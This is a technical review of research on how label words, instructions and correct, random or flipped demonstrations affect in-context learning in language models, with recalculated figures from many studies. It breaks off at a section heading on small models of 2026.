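Si and colleagues conclude that all four methods are less effective when the model already strongly prefers another rule. The length results support this for instructions. Text-davinci-002 received nearly the same length instruction for online comments as for reviews. Its agreement with length rose from 54.1% to 80.4% on the comments, where it had no strong preference, but only from 1.4% to 18.9% on the reviews. The results on the comments show that the model could judge length and follow the awkwardly worded instruction. Its preference for sentiment on the reviews is the most obvious remaining difference, although the two kinds of text may differ in other ways.

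For label words, the strength of the preference predicts much less. "Short" and "long" brought agreement to 79.7% on the comments and 72.3% on the reviews, a small gap for such different starting points. The hint for review source overcame a preference of 92.4% for sentiment, but the hint for word overlap failed against a preference of only 60.8% for implication.

More recent models are also harder to correct when they report high confidence. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models only the name of a category, such as "toxic", and then checked whether further guidance corrected their mistakes. Definitions, examples or both corrected 34.8% of them. The share fell from 51.8% when the model had reported a confidence between 60% and 70% to 20.8% when it had reported more than 90%. Some of the confident "mistakes" may be errors in the dataset's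 labels, in which case these figures overstate how much the models resist correction. The name alone gave an average accuracy of 80.3%, and four examples raised it by only 1.2 points.

### Do the label words contain a hint at all?

In many of the failures, Si and colleagues used the labels "yes" and "no", so only the question before the label referred to the rule. The next table separates rival rules with yes/no labels from those where at least one label named a value of the property, such as "short", "movie" or "government". It shows the average change in text-davinci-002's agreement with the rival rule, in percentage points, calculated from the detailed results.

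| Method | Label names a value (9 results) | Labels are yes/no (8 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | +47 | +2 |
| Instruction | +29 | +15 |
| Template explanation | +45 | +19 |
| Half the demonstrations unambiguous | +25 | +16 |

This comparison leaves out one result that pools gender, which had the labels "female" and "male", with sexuality, which had "yes" and "no".

The lower three rows are a control, because those methods used 1 and 0 for every rule. These methods also had less effect on the rules in the right-hand column, so those rules were probably harder to steer towards. But the methods still raised agreement by 15 to 19 points, while yes/no labels with a question raised it by about 2. Label words therefore failed mostly where they gave no information about the rival rule.

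Length provides a closer comparison. With "short" and "long" as labels, agreement rose by 70.9 points on the reviews, 25.6 on the comments and 38.6 on BoolQ. In MultiNLI the prompt had "Shorter?" followed by "yes" or "no", and agreement fell from 27.3% to 22.8%. The MultiNLI rule compares the lengths of two sentences, which is a slightly different judgement. But explanations raised agreement with it to 53.8%, so the model had some ability to apply it.

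In the two datasets with pairs of texts, "yes" and "no" may even have suggested the wrong rule. They are the normal answers to a BoolQ question, and Si and colleagues also used them as label words for implication in MultiNLI. Text-davinci-002's agreement with word overlap in BoolQ fell from 28.7% to 21.5% when the labels changed from digits to "yes" and "no". A person who read "Overlap? yes" after each example would know that the label referred to overlap, but the familiar use of "yes" and "no" seems to have influenced the model more than the question "Overlap?" did.

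The uninformative label "other" doesn't explain the result for final punctuation, where the labels were "period" and "other", with "other" standing for exclamation marks. The labels "movie" and "other" also name only one of the two classes, yet they raised agreement with review source to 99.5%.

### Can the model compute the feature?

Si and colleagues suspect that properties such as word overlap are harder for models to recognise. In text-davinci-002, none of the four methods brought agreement with overlap in MultiNLI much above half. Unambiguous demonstrations did best, at 51.9%. One would expect this if the model couldn't tell which pairs met the overlap rule.

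The base model, davinci, complicates this explanation. Under neutral labels, it agreed with overlap on 69.5% of the pairs, so it must have been using overlap or something close to it. It may have been responding to roughly how similar two sentences were, without being able to check that every word of one appeared in the other. All four methods either lowered its agreement slightly or left it at an even split.

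The base model, davinci, could sort the online comments by capital letters, but hinting at that rule made it less likely to follow it. It agreed with the rule 67.6% of the time under neutral labels and 81.9% with unambiguous demonstrations, but only 51.2% when the hint was "Uppercase words?" with yes/no labels.

The results for final punctuation remain unexplained. Eight unambiguous demonstrations raised text-davinci-002's agreement from 0.9% to only 2.0%. Explanations raised it to 49.5%, which could mean that the model followed punctuation half the time or that it had started to guess.

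To add the missing control, researchers could ask the model directly whether each test review ends with an exclamation mark, with no demonstrations in the prompt. If almost all the answers were correct, an inability to detect the exclamation mark could not explain the failure. They could then repeat the original test with the labels "exclamation" and "period", "yes" and "no", or 1 and 0, each with and without the question, to measure how much of the hint comes from the labels and how much from the question. Running the same prompts on texts with no clear sentiment would remove the competing preference for sentiment while leaving the punctuation rule unchanged.

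*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* tested four models on pictures that combine conflicting cues from different objects. Written prompts such as "Which option best describes the left half of the image?" steered the models almost perfectly between left and right or top and bottom, but barely changed which colour channel they relied on. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the objects from the models' internal activity. At best, the probes were right 96% to 99% of the time for position, but only 49% for colour. Prompts therefore failed on some of the cues that were hardest to identify from the models' internal activity.

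The same study found that models often identified a rule without applying it. When all five examples in a prompt followed the text written across the picture, the models named this rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations but chose the answer given by the text in only 3% to 35% of cases, even though the feature was easy to compute. A complete test of label words would therefore also have to ask the model which rule the examples follow.

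A weak probe reading doesn't prove that a model can't use a feature. The researchers trained small sets of extra input vectors for two of the models, leaving the models unchanged. These vectors raised reliance on the foreground, the background, fine detail or coarse detail to between 87% and 99%, compared with at most 68% for written prompts.

### Names, instructions and examples in later studies

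No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on ambiguous text prompts. The closest work compares category names, written guidance and labelled examples on tasks where all three point to the same answer. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on three sets of political texts. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 score of 0.449 with category names alone and 0.548 with a full codebook defining each category. It scored 0.778 with no codebook and 20 labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the report. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds a category's texts without including others.

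The examples outperformed the names, but they did more than specify the task. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. On two of the three datasets, Mishra and colleagues recovered 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain without the language model, by taking the most common label among the similar examples. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the answers to nearly identical cases. A user whose examples are few or not closely matched to the new texts would not get this benefit.

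The relative weight of words and examples also depends on how many examples there are. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a theorem limits how much the choice of instruction can change the probability of an answer. Once there are enough demonstrations, the difference between two instructions *i* and *i′* satisfies

|p(answer | i) − p(answer | i′)| ≤ 2β e^(−αN)

where N is the number of demonstrations and α and β are positive constants. The influence of the instruction thus shrinks exponentially, even if the same wrong instruction accompanies every example.

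An experiment with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave results in line with this. The task was three-digit addition, with "×" written in place of "+" throughout but the correct sums as answers. The symbol strongly influenced the model's output when there were few examples, and less as their number rose towards 50. When the wrong symbol varied from one example to the next, a case the theorem excludes, its influence grew with more examples.

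The theorem assumes that the examples can distinguish between the possible tasks. If they are ambiguous, adding more like them gives the model no new reason to discount an instruction, and the same reasoning should apply to label words.

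## Do label words affect accuracy when the task is not in doubt?

When a user sorts film reviews by sentiment, the examples usually make the task clear, with no second rule that could explain the labels. Label words might therefore matter less here than in the tests by Si and colleagues. The evidence comes partly from fine-tuning and partly from in-context learning.

### Swapping two words in a fine-tuned model

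Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable film reviews. The template put "It was ___." after each review, and only the label words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five random draws of the data.

| Favourable / unfavourable | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
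| cat / dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| no label words (ordinary fine-tuning) | 81.4% | 3.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises as the words match the classes better, but the top three rows give this conclusion little support. If we treat the draws as independent, the standard error of a difference between two rows is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the rows' standard deviations. For "great/terrible" and "good/bad" it is 0.6 points, three times the observed difference. For "great/terrible" and "cat/dog" it is 0.7 points, so the gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance.

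Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, or about three standard errors, which is the clearest result. The swapped words did not do measurably better than ordinary fine-tuning, with a gap of 1.8 points and a standard error of 3.5. A draw-by-draw comparison would be more precise, but Gao and colleagues report only the means and spreads.

With "great/terrible", accuracy hardly depended on which 32 reviews the model trained on, but with the words swapped, it varied a lot from one set of reviews to another. Swapping the label words turns the model's correct answers before fine-tuning into errors and its errors into correct answers, so a model that would start at 80% with the natural assignment starts at 20% with the reverse. Fine-tuning then has to undo the association, and some sets of 32 reviews were probably enough for this while others weren't.

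Accuracy differs by 5.3 points between "cat/dog" and "dog/cat", although neither word seems related to sentiment. The standard error is 2.5, so chance may explain some of the gap. "Dog" is also informal English for a bad film, and if RoBERTa learned this use, "cat/dog" was a weakly semantic verbalizer and "dog/cat" a weakly reversed one.

A second test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With "Yes" for implication, "Maybe" for neither and "No" for contradiction, accuracy was 77.2%. Rotating the words to "Maybe", "No" and "Yes" lowered it to 60.6%, a drop of six standard errors. That was still 12 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, so the prompt format helped even with the wrong words. With the original words, moving the template's blank from between the two sentences to the end lowered accuracy to 65.8%.

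### Label words against instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, compared the effects of templates and label words on a larger scale, using more than 30 templates and 13 sets of label words. The main two-class task was to decide whether one passage implies another. Some templates asked the right question, some asked a misleading one, and others put an irrelevant sentence between the passages, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock.

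With "yes" and "no" as label words, models fine-tuned with irrelevant templates learned as fast as models fine-tuned with proper instructions. GPT-3, given 16 demonstrations in context, also did about equally well with both. Some models did worse with misleading templates, but not consistently.

Changing the label words had a much larger effect. Webson and Pavlick report this result for two fine-tuned models, ALBERT (235 million parameters) and the instruction-tuned T0 (3 billion). They don't report it for GPT-3, so it is not evidence about in-context learning.

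| Label words | Example (implied / not implied) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | yes / no | Fastest learning |
| Similar in meaning | agree / disagree | Slower, with a gap that closed only at 256 examples |
| Arbitrary | cat / dog | Median accuracy often struggled to reach 60%, even with 64 examples |
| Reversed | no / yes | Median 22.2 points below yes/no at 32 examples (ALBERT, best instruction) |

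The label words could matter more than the template. T0 learned substantially faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that...?" with "cat" and "dog". A person would find the second prompt easier, since it states the task and they would only have to replace "yes" and "no" with "cat" and "dog".

Reversing the words lowered accuracy more than twice as much here as in the sentiment test, although both models trained on 32 examples. Arbitrary words barely affected accuracy on sentiment but greatly reduced it on implication. The models differ, so this comparison is loose. A pretrained model probably represents sentiment clearly enough to learn to link it to any word from a few examples. Implication is harder, and the model may depend more on what it already associates with "yes" after a passage and a claim.

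Familiarity may partly explain the advantage of "yes" and "no" over "agree" and "disagree", which give much the same hint. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) studied models trained on many tasks with written definitions. It found that removing the list of label words from a definition made no difference when the models had seen those words in training, and did the most harm when the words were new.

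Webson and Pavlick took the success of irrelevant templates as a sign that models don't understand instructions as people do. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the text between the passages was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. In a 2023 follow-up, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues gave crowd workers similar prompts with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. With the same complaint, people scored 79% and GPT-4 scored 75%. The researchers deliberately chose easy examples, so 79% isn't directly comparable with 72%. But the result shows that two passages and a choice between "Yes" and "No" are often enough for people to guess the task.

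When the instructions were misleading, people usually performed the task they described, while T0++ and Flan-T5, both instruction-tuned, tended to judge implication anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like the people. The follow-up changes how to interpret the template results, but it didn't vary the answer words, so it doesn't change the findings on label words.

### Wrong labels from the right vocabulary

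In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether in-context learning needs correct labels in the demonstrations by replacing every label with a random choice from the task's own label words. A financial news sentence about rising revenue, for example, might be labeled "neutral".

The study covered six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice. The two largest models ran on only six datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Min and colleagues scored every model in two ways, and so count 12 models. The direct method is the decision rule given earlier. The channel method reverses it and measures how probable the input is after each label word.

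Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models still did better than with no demonstrations.

Min and colleagues also tested random English words as labels on nine of the datasets. For each prompt, they drew as many words as there were classes from a list of 61,569 and assigned them at random to the demonstrations. The sentence about revenue might now be labeled "unanimity" and the next one "wave". With direct scoring, performance was 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the task's own vocabulary. Neither condition gave the model a correct link between inputs and labels, so the difference comes from the vocabulary. With channel scoring, the loss was at most 2 points. They suggest this is because a channel model takes the label word as input and never has to produce it.

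"Unanimity" and "wave" stood for no class, so they could not be counted as right answers. The models had to answer with the original label words, which had not appeared as labels in the prompt. The 5 to 16 points therefore don't show how much accuracy models lose with neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar", which each stand for one class.

Leaving a correct label word out of the demonstrations can itself lower accuracy, as Liu found with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to name one of four animals from a description, and their accuracy was 78% to 92% when the demonstrations were balanced and correct. When "dog" never appeared among the labels, accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 1% in one model and about 45% in the other two. With random labels drawn from all four animals, accuracy was 45% to 73%. Having the right word in the prompt therefore helped two of the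 three models a lot, even though it was often paired with the wrong description. But random labels also lowered accuracy more than the averages of Min and colleagues would suggest.

### What the average leaves out

A reply came within months. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, tested two models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), on 17 classification datasets, 15 of which Min and colleagues had also used. They varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line:

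accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ averaged 0.309 across the datasets, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Random labels are right half the time in a balanced two-class task, so the line implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than 2.6. One reason is that Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring here, and they found that channel scoring makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. They also measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had used macro-F1, which weights each class equally.

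A second measure compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of demonstrations:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. At 0, random labels work as well as correct ones, and at 1, they remove the entire benefit or do worse. The ratios below are calculated from their detailed results.

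| Task | Model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 0.24 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% | 1 |
| Type of question | GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 67.4% | 42.6% | 0.54 |
| Type of question | GPT-J | 21.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% | 0.77 |
| Financial news | GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 80.2% | 33.6% | 0.80 |
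| Financial news | GPT-J | 29.6% | 71.0% | 20.2% | 1 |

On the same film reviews, random labels lowered one model's accuracy by 3 points and the other's by 37. A user can't use an average over models and datasets to predict which drop to expect. The average also includes tasks that the models could hardly do. On the two-class implication task that Webson and Pavlick used, GPT-NeoX's accuracy fell only from 57.0% with correct labels to 55.9% with random ones, because the correct labels had barely helped.

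Some of the reply's evidence that correct labels matter is weaker than it looks. The steepest slope, 0.815, comes from a hate-speech dataset in which almost 90% of the posts belong to one class. With no demonstrations, GPT-NeoX had an accuracy of 89.5%, the same as a model that gives every post the majority label. Its accuracy was 85.0% with correct labels and 13.2% when every label was wrong, but its macro-F1 was about 47 with correct labels, with no demonstrations, and when the correct labels were shuffled among the posts. The model apparently learned from the correct labels which class was common, but little about hate speech.

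To address this problem, Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of demonstrations per class. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. On financial news, GPT-NeoX's macro-F1 also fell from 75.7 with correct labels to 41.4 with random ones, so class frequencies alone did not explain the loss.

### Two sources of information

In the same study, Yoo and colleagues also tested prompts on eight datasets that kept every demonstration in its correct group but replaced the label words with letters, numbers or random tokens. These prompts did better than prompts with the real label words assigned at random. Letters and numbers worked better than random tokens, perhaps because the tokens had misleading meanings.

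Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of meaningful or unrelated words with correct or random assignment.

| Assignment to the demonstrations | Words that name the classes | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual prompt | Better than class names assigned at random |
| Random | Small average loss, but very large in some cases | A further loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring |

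Demonstrations can thus help in two ways. The model can recognize a familiar task from the label words, and it can learn from the pairing of texts with labels which label a text should get. Min and colleagues attribute their result to task recognition. A model trained on many reviews already associates praise with "positive", so film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" are enough to bring out this association, even if half the labels are wrong.

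The odds calculation from Tong and colleagues, used earlier for length and sentiment, suggests why random errors might do limited damage. A review with the wrong label is evidence against sorting by sentiment, but random errors don't consistently favour any other rule, so the prior odds and the label words together can still favour sentiment. Flipped labels, however, all support the same alternative rule, and some large models follow them.

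This explanation requires a task the model has already learned. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) used a task that no model could have learned beforehand, which was to decide which of two co-authors of the paper had written a private message. LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than guessing, and they could only have learned the two writing styles from correctly labelled messages in the prompt. Researchers therefore distinguish between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one from the prompt.

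### What later studies changed

Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test on nine tasks with LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models. When correct demonstrations beat guessing, random labels almost always lowered the probability of the right answer. They lowered it on all nine tasks for the largest LLaMa-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. On film reviews, that model's average log-probability for the right label fell by 0.51, so the right label was typically about 1.7 times as probable with correct demonstrations as with random ones.

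A drop in the model's certainty lowers accuracy only if another label becomes more probable than the right one. Among the Falcon models, only one of the larger ones lost much accuracy on the film reviews, though all became less certain. Kossen and colleagues give three further reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, and the harm grows with more demonstrations. Only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly. On some tasks, their models did little better than guessing.

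More recent work supports the revision. *Learn to Select* (2025) found that wrong labels can change accuracy substantially, though reversing them did less harm when classifying sentences as subjective or objective than when classifying sentiment. The finding that demonstrations need label words at all has held up better. Min and colleagues found that demonstrations without labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen*, the study of illicit promotion, also found that demonstrations without labels were worse than none. In one comparison in that study, the original label words beat abstract ones at every number of demonstrations, but abstract labels were still better than no demonstrations.

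Wrong labels reduce accuracy most when they are consistent and the demonstrations closely resemble the new text. Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to classify reports of political violence, and included 20 similar labeled reports in each prompt. When they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in those demonstrations, the model's weighted F1 score against the original categories fell from 0.774 to 0.455. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 0.806 to 0.430. The prompts still contained the correct definitions of the two categories.

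## What happens when label words contradict the examples or mean nothing?

Consistently swapping two labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", makes the demonstrations contradict the words' meanings. The model's answers then show whether it relied on the demonstrations or the meanings. Neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar" show how well the model does when the words give it no help.

### The flipped and unrelated tests

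*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports both tests on five model families: GPT-3, the instruction-tuned InstructGPT, the code-writing Codex, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. The seven tasks included classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class and no instruction.

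In the flipped test, Lu and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels. In a two-class task, the labels are random at 50% and all reversed at 100%. For the complaint "Dull and badly acted.", a model that follows the meaning of the words answers "negative" and is marked correct, while a model that follows the flipped demonstrations answers "positive" and is marked wrong.

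A model that guesses scores about 50%. To score well below that, it has to tell complaints from praise and then give the opposite word, so low accuracy is a sign that it has learned the flipped labels. We can estimate how often it uses them. Suppose the model recognises the true class with probability q, and follows the flipped labels on a share f of the inputs. Then

accuracy = f(1 − q) + (1 − f)q, which gives f = (q − accuracy) / (2q − 1)

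Text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. If it recognised the true class equally often in both cases (q = 0.903), it followed the flipped demonstrations on about 84% of inputs (f = 0.84). If flipping also made it worse at recognising the classes, that share would be higher.

The small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of label words emerges with size. But the accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including davinci, the largest, fell only to about 50%. Lu and colleagues count davinci as "small" because it behaves like the small models, which makes the conclusion partly circular. Davinci also did no better than guessing on the duplicate-question and implication tasks even with correct labels, so those tasks could hardly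 pull its average below 50%.

### Labels that mean nothing

When "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the class names, large models lost little accuracy, but small ones lost a lot. On the implication and hate speech tasks, with eight demonstrations per class, two smaller Codex models were near chance, while the largest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. For code-davinci-002, digits, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "Foo" and "Bar", and often about as well as the real class names.

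Models almost always scored higher with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The gap was widest in middle-sized models, reaching 74 percentage points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. Such a model can learn a new name for a class but can't learn to use an existing name for the opposite class.

Other words in the prompt can make neutral labels harder for a model to use. When Lu and colleagues replaced the plain "Input" and "Output" template with one that named the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model got worse at using "Foo" and "Bar" on all three tasks they tried, while the largest was almost unaffected. Perhaps the word "Sentiment" made the small model favour "positive" and "negative", which were no longer possible answers.

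In sentiment tasks, the model has already learned the categories, and the demonstrations only have to supply their new names. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that the model could not have learned beforehand. Each input was a list of numbers, classified by whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. With 16 numbers per input, code-davinci-002 beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller Codex models by at most 9. PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, the longest they were tested on.

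### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways demonstrations can help. "Task recognition" needs only the texts and the set of labels, while "task learning" needs each text paired with its label.

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning with three kinds of prompt. Correct labels allow both abilities, random labels allow only recognition, and abstract labels such as digits require learning. Because models associate "0" with negative sentiment, they randomly reassigned digits to classes for each test input. They averaged results over 16 datasets for GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

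With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with model size, more so for sentiment than for implication, which is the harder task. Only the larger models gained from extra demonstrations. In the largest models, abstract labels gave higher accuracy than random ones once the prompt had more than 16 demonstrations.

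The prompts with abstract labels also left out any wording that described the task, which may explain some of the accuracy that small models lost. The results for davinci also conflict across studies. Pan and colleagues report that with 16 demonstrations it did as well with digits as with the real class names. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, "Foo" and "Bar" reduced its accuracy more than that of the smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks. The choice of label may be part of the explanation, since Pan and colleagues found that digits and letters work better than symbols such as "@" and "#", but the datasets and templates differed too.

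The abilities are also less distinct than their names suggest. Pan and colleagues point out that a model could link an abstract label to a concept it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

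### How many contradictory examples does it take?

Lu and colleagues used a fixed number of demonstrations for their flipped test. Kossen and colleagues started with none and added more until the prompt was full, scoring the answers against the flipped labels. Accuracy rose significantly above guessing, which they say contradicts the claim that small models don't change their predictions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small, since the smallest models Kossen and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters and the smallest GPT-3 model has 350 million.

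The models learned the flipped labels but remained less certain of their answers. Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. Entropy levelled off at a higher value with flipped labels than with the usual ones. For LLaMa-2 on film reviews, the gap was 0.52 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.17 in the 70-billion-parameter one. On news topics, the gap grew from 0.75 to 1.00, so greater size didn't reliably remove the influence of the words.

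Models learned the neutral labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones, and it made little difference which letter stood for which class. Kossen and colleagues also told the models that the labels were flipped, which helped at first but stopped helping as the number of demonstrations grew. When the prompt had equal numbers of normal and flipped labels, models tended to follow whichever kind came last.

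Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for the effect of adding demonstrations. Like the account by Tong and colleagues, it treats in-context learning as inference. Applied to flipped labels, it gives

log odds(flipped : usual) = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The prior odds favour the usual meaning, so their logarithm is negative. With α between 0 and 1, each new demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. The two readings are equally likely when

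N = (−log prior odds / γ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, a preference twice as strong in log odds takes four times as many demonstrations to overcome. As demonstrations are added, the probability of a flipped answer stays low, rises quickly around this crossing point, and then levels off near its maximum.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model mainly to prompts that gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a persona, and then to financial news with permuted sentiment labels. On the news task, they varied the number of demonstrations and shifted Llama's internal activity towards the permuted labels. Their model's predictions for held-out cases had a correlation of 0.96 with the observed probabilities. Llama eventually gave the permuted labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona.

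On this account, a model will seem unable to learn flipped labels if the test stops before the crossing point, but able to learn them in a longer test. The formula doesn't explain the lasting uncertainty that Kossen and colleagues observed, because its log odds keep growing with N. Kossen and colleagues couldn't check whether hundreds more demonstrations would have closed the gap, because their prompts had reached the models' input limits.

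### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of instruction tuning fairly well, because each Flan-PaLM model started as the PaLM model of the same size. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell meaningfully below chance. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, however, instruction tuning helped. The smallest Flan-PaLM model beat its PaLM counterpart by 9.6 points on average and almost matched a PaLM model nearly eight times its size. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps models learn new mappings but strengthens the influence of familiar words even more.

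This can't be true of all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and its accuracy fell further than any PaLM model's when the labels were flipped. Lu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of tuning in OpenAI's models because OpenAI had not published enough about how it built them. The content of the tuning data may matter more than whether a model was instruction-tuned at all.

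*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model can succeed on ordinary instruction-tuning data without studying the demonstrations, because both the instruction and the class names identify the task. Symbol tuning removes both clues. Wei, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with no instructions, replacing the class names with labels drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of characters. The model could learn what a label meant only from the demonstrations in the prompt.

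The table shows average accuracy on 11 other tasks before and after symbol tuning. The test prompts had four demonstrations per class, no instructions, and neutral labels that were absent from the tuning data. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM model | Real class names, before → after | Neutral labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 61.6% → 54.3% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 70.0% → 70.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
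| 540 billion | 77.4% → 78.8% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

After symbol tuning, the smallest model lost 7.3 points when it was given the real class names. Wei and colleagues suspect that the tuning overwrote some of its prior knowledge. The larger models improved with neutral labels and had no such loss with the real names.

Symbol tuning also made the models more likely to follow flipped labels, although the tuning data had none. Here Wei and colleagues flipped the test labels as well, so a higher score means that the model followed the demonstrations more often. Scores rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model, 33.7 in the middle one and 34.0 in the largest, which brought the average only to about chance. The tuned models no longer consistently gave the original labels, but on most tasks they didn't consistently give the flipped ones either.

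In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. In-context learning alone performed very poorly. Fine-tuning on the flipped task worked much better, especially when the training prompts included demonstrations.

### A score that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* concludes that small models can't learn flipped labels from a prompt. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions.

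The rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and its flipped version. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both. The table shows what the measure would give for three imaginary models on a balanced two-class task.

| Behaviour under flipped labels | Matches true label | Matches flipped label | "Override rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flip | 100% | 0% | 0% |
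| Follows the flip perfectly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A model that learned the flipped labels perfectly would get the same score as one that ignored them, so the reported zero can't show which of the two happened. The paper's abstract instead describes the rate as correctness under the flipped labels. That would be a sensible measure, and the paper reports it as "prompt alignment". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prompt alignment on the film reviews of SST-2 was 52.6% with eight demonstrations.

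On the same reviews, this model scored 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. One flipped demonstration lowered its sentiment accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the demonstrations were clearly changing its answers. Their effect was still growing when the test stopped. As in the tests by Si and colleagues, though, a score near 50% could also come from guessing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* similarly found that twelve flipped demonstrations left three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters close to undecided.

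The prompts also made the flip unusually hard to follow. Each began with a statement that the model was a sentiment classifier and an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG. That instruction makes "POS" the right answer for a favourable review, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted it as well as the words' meanings. Lu and colleagues gave no such instruction and used 32 demonstrations for a two-class task. Bigelow and colleagues got flipped answers by using more demonstrations with the model that *Semantic Anchors* examines most closely.

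### Other small models, and models of 2026

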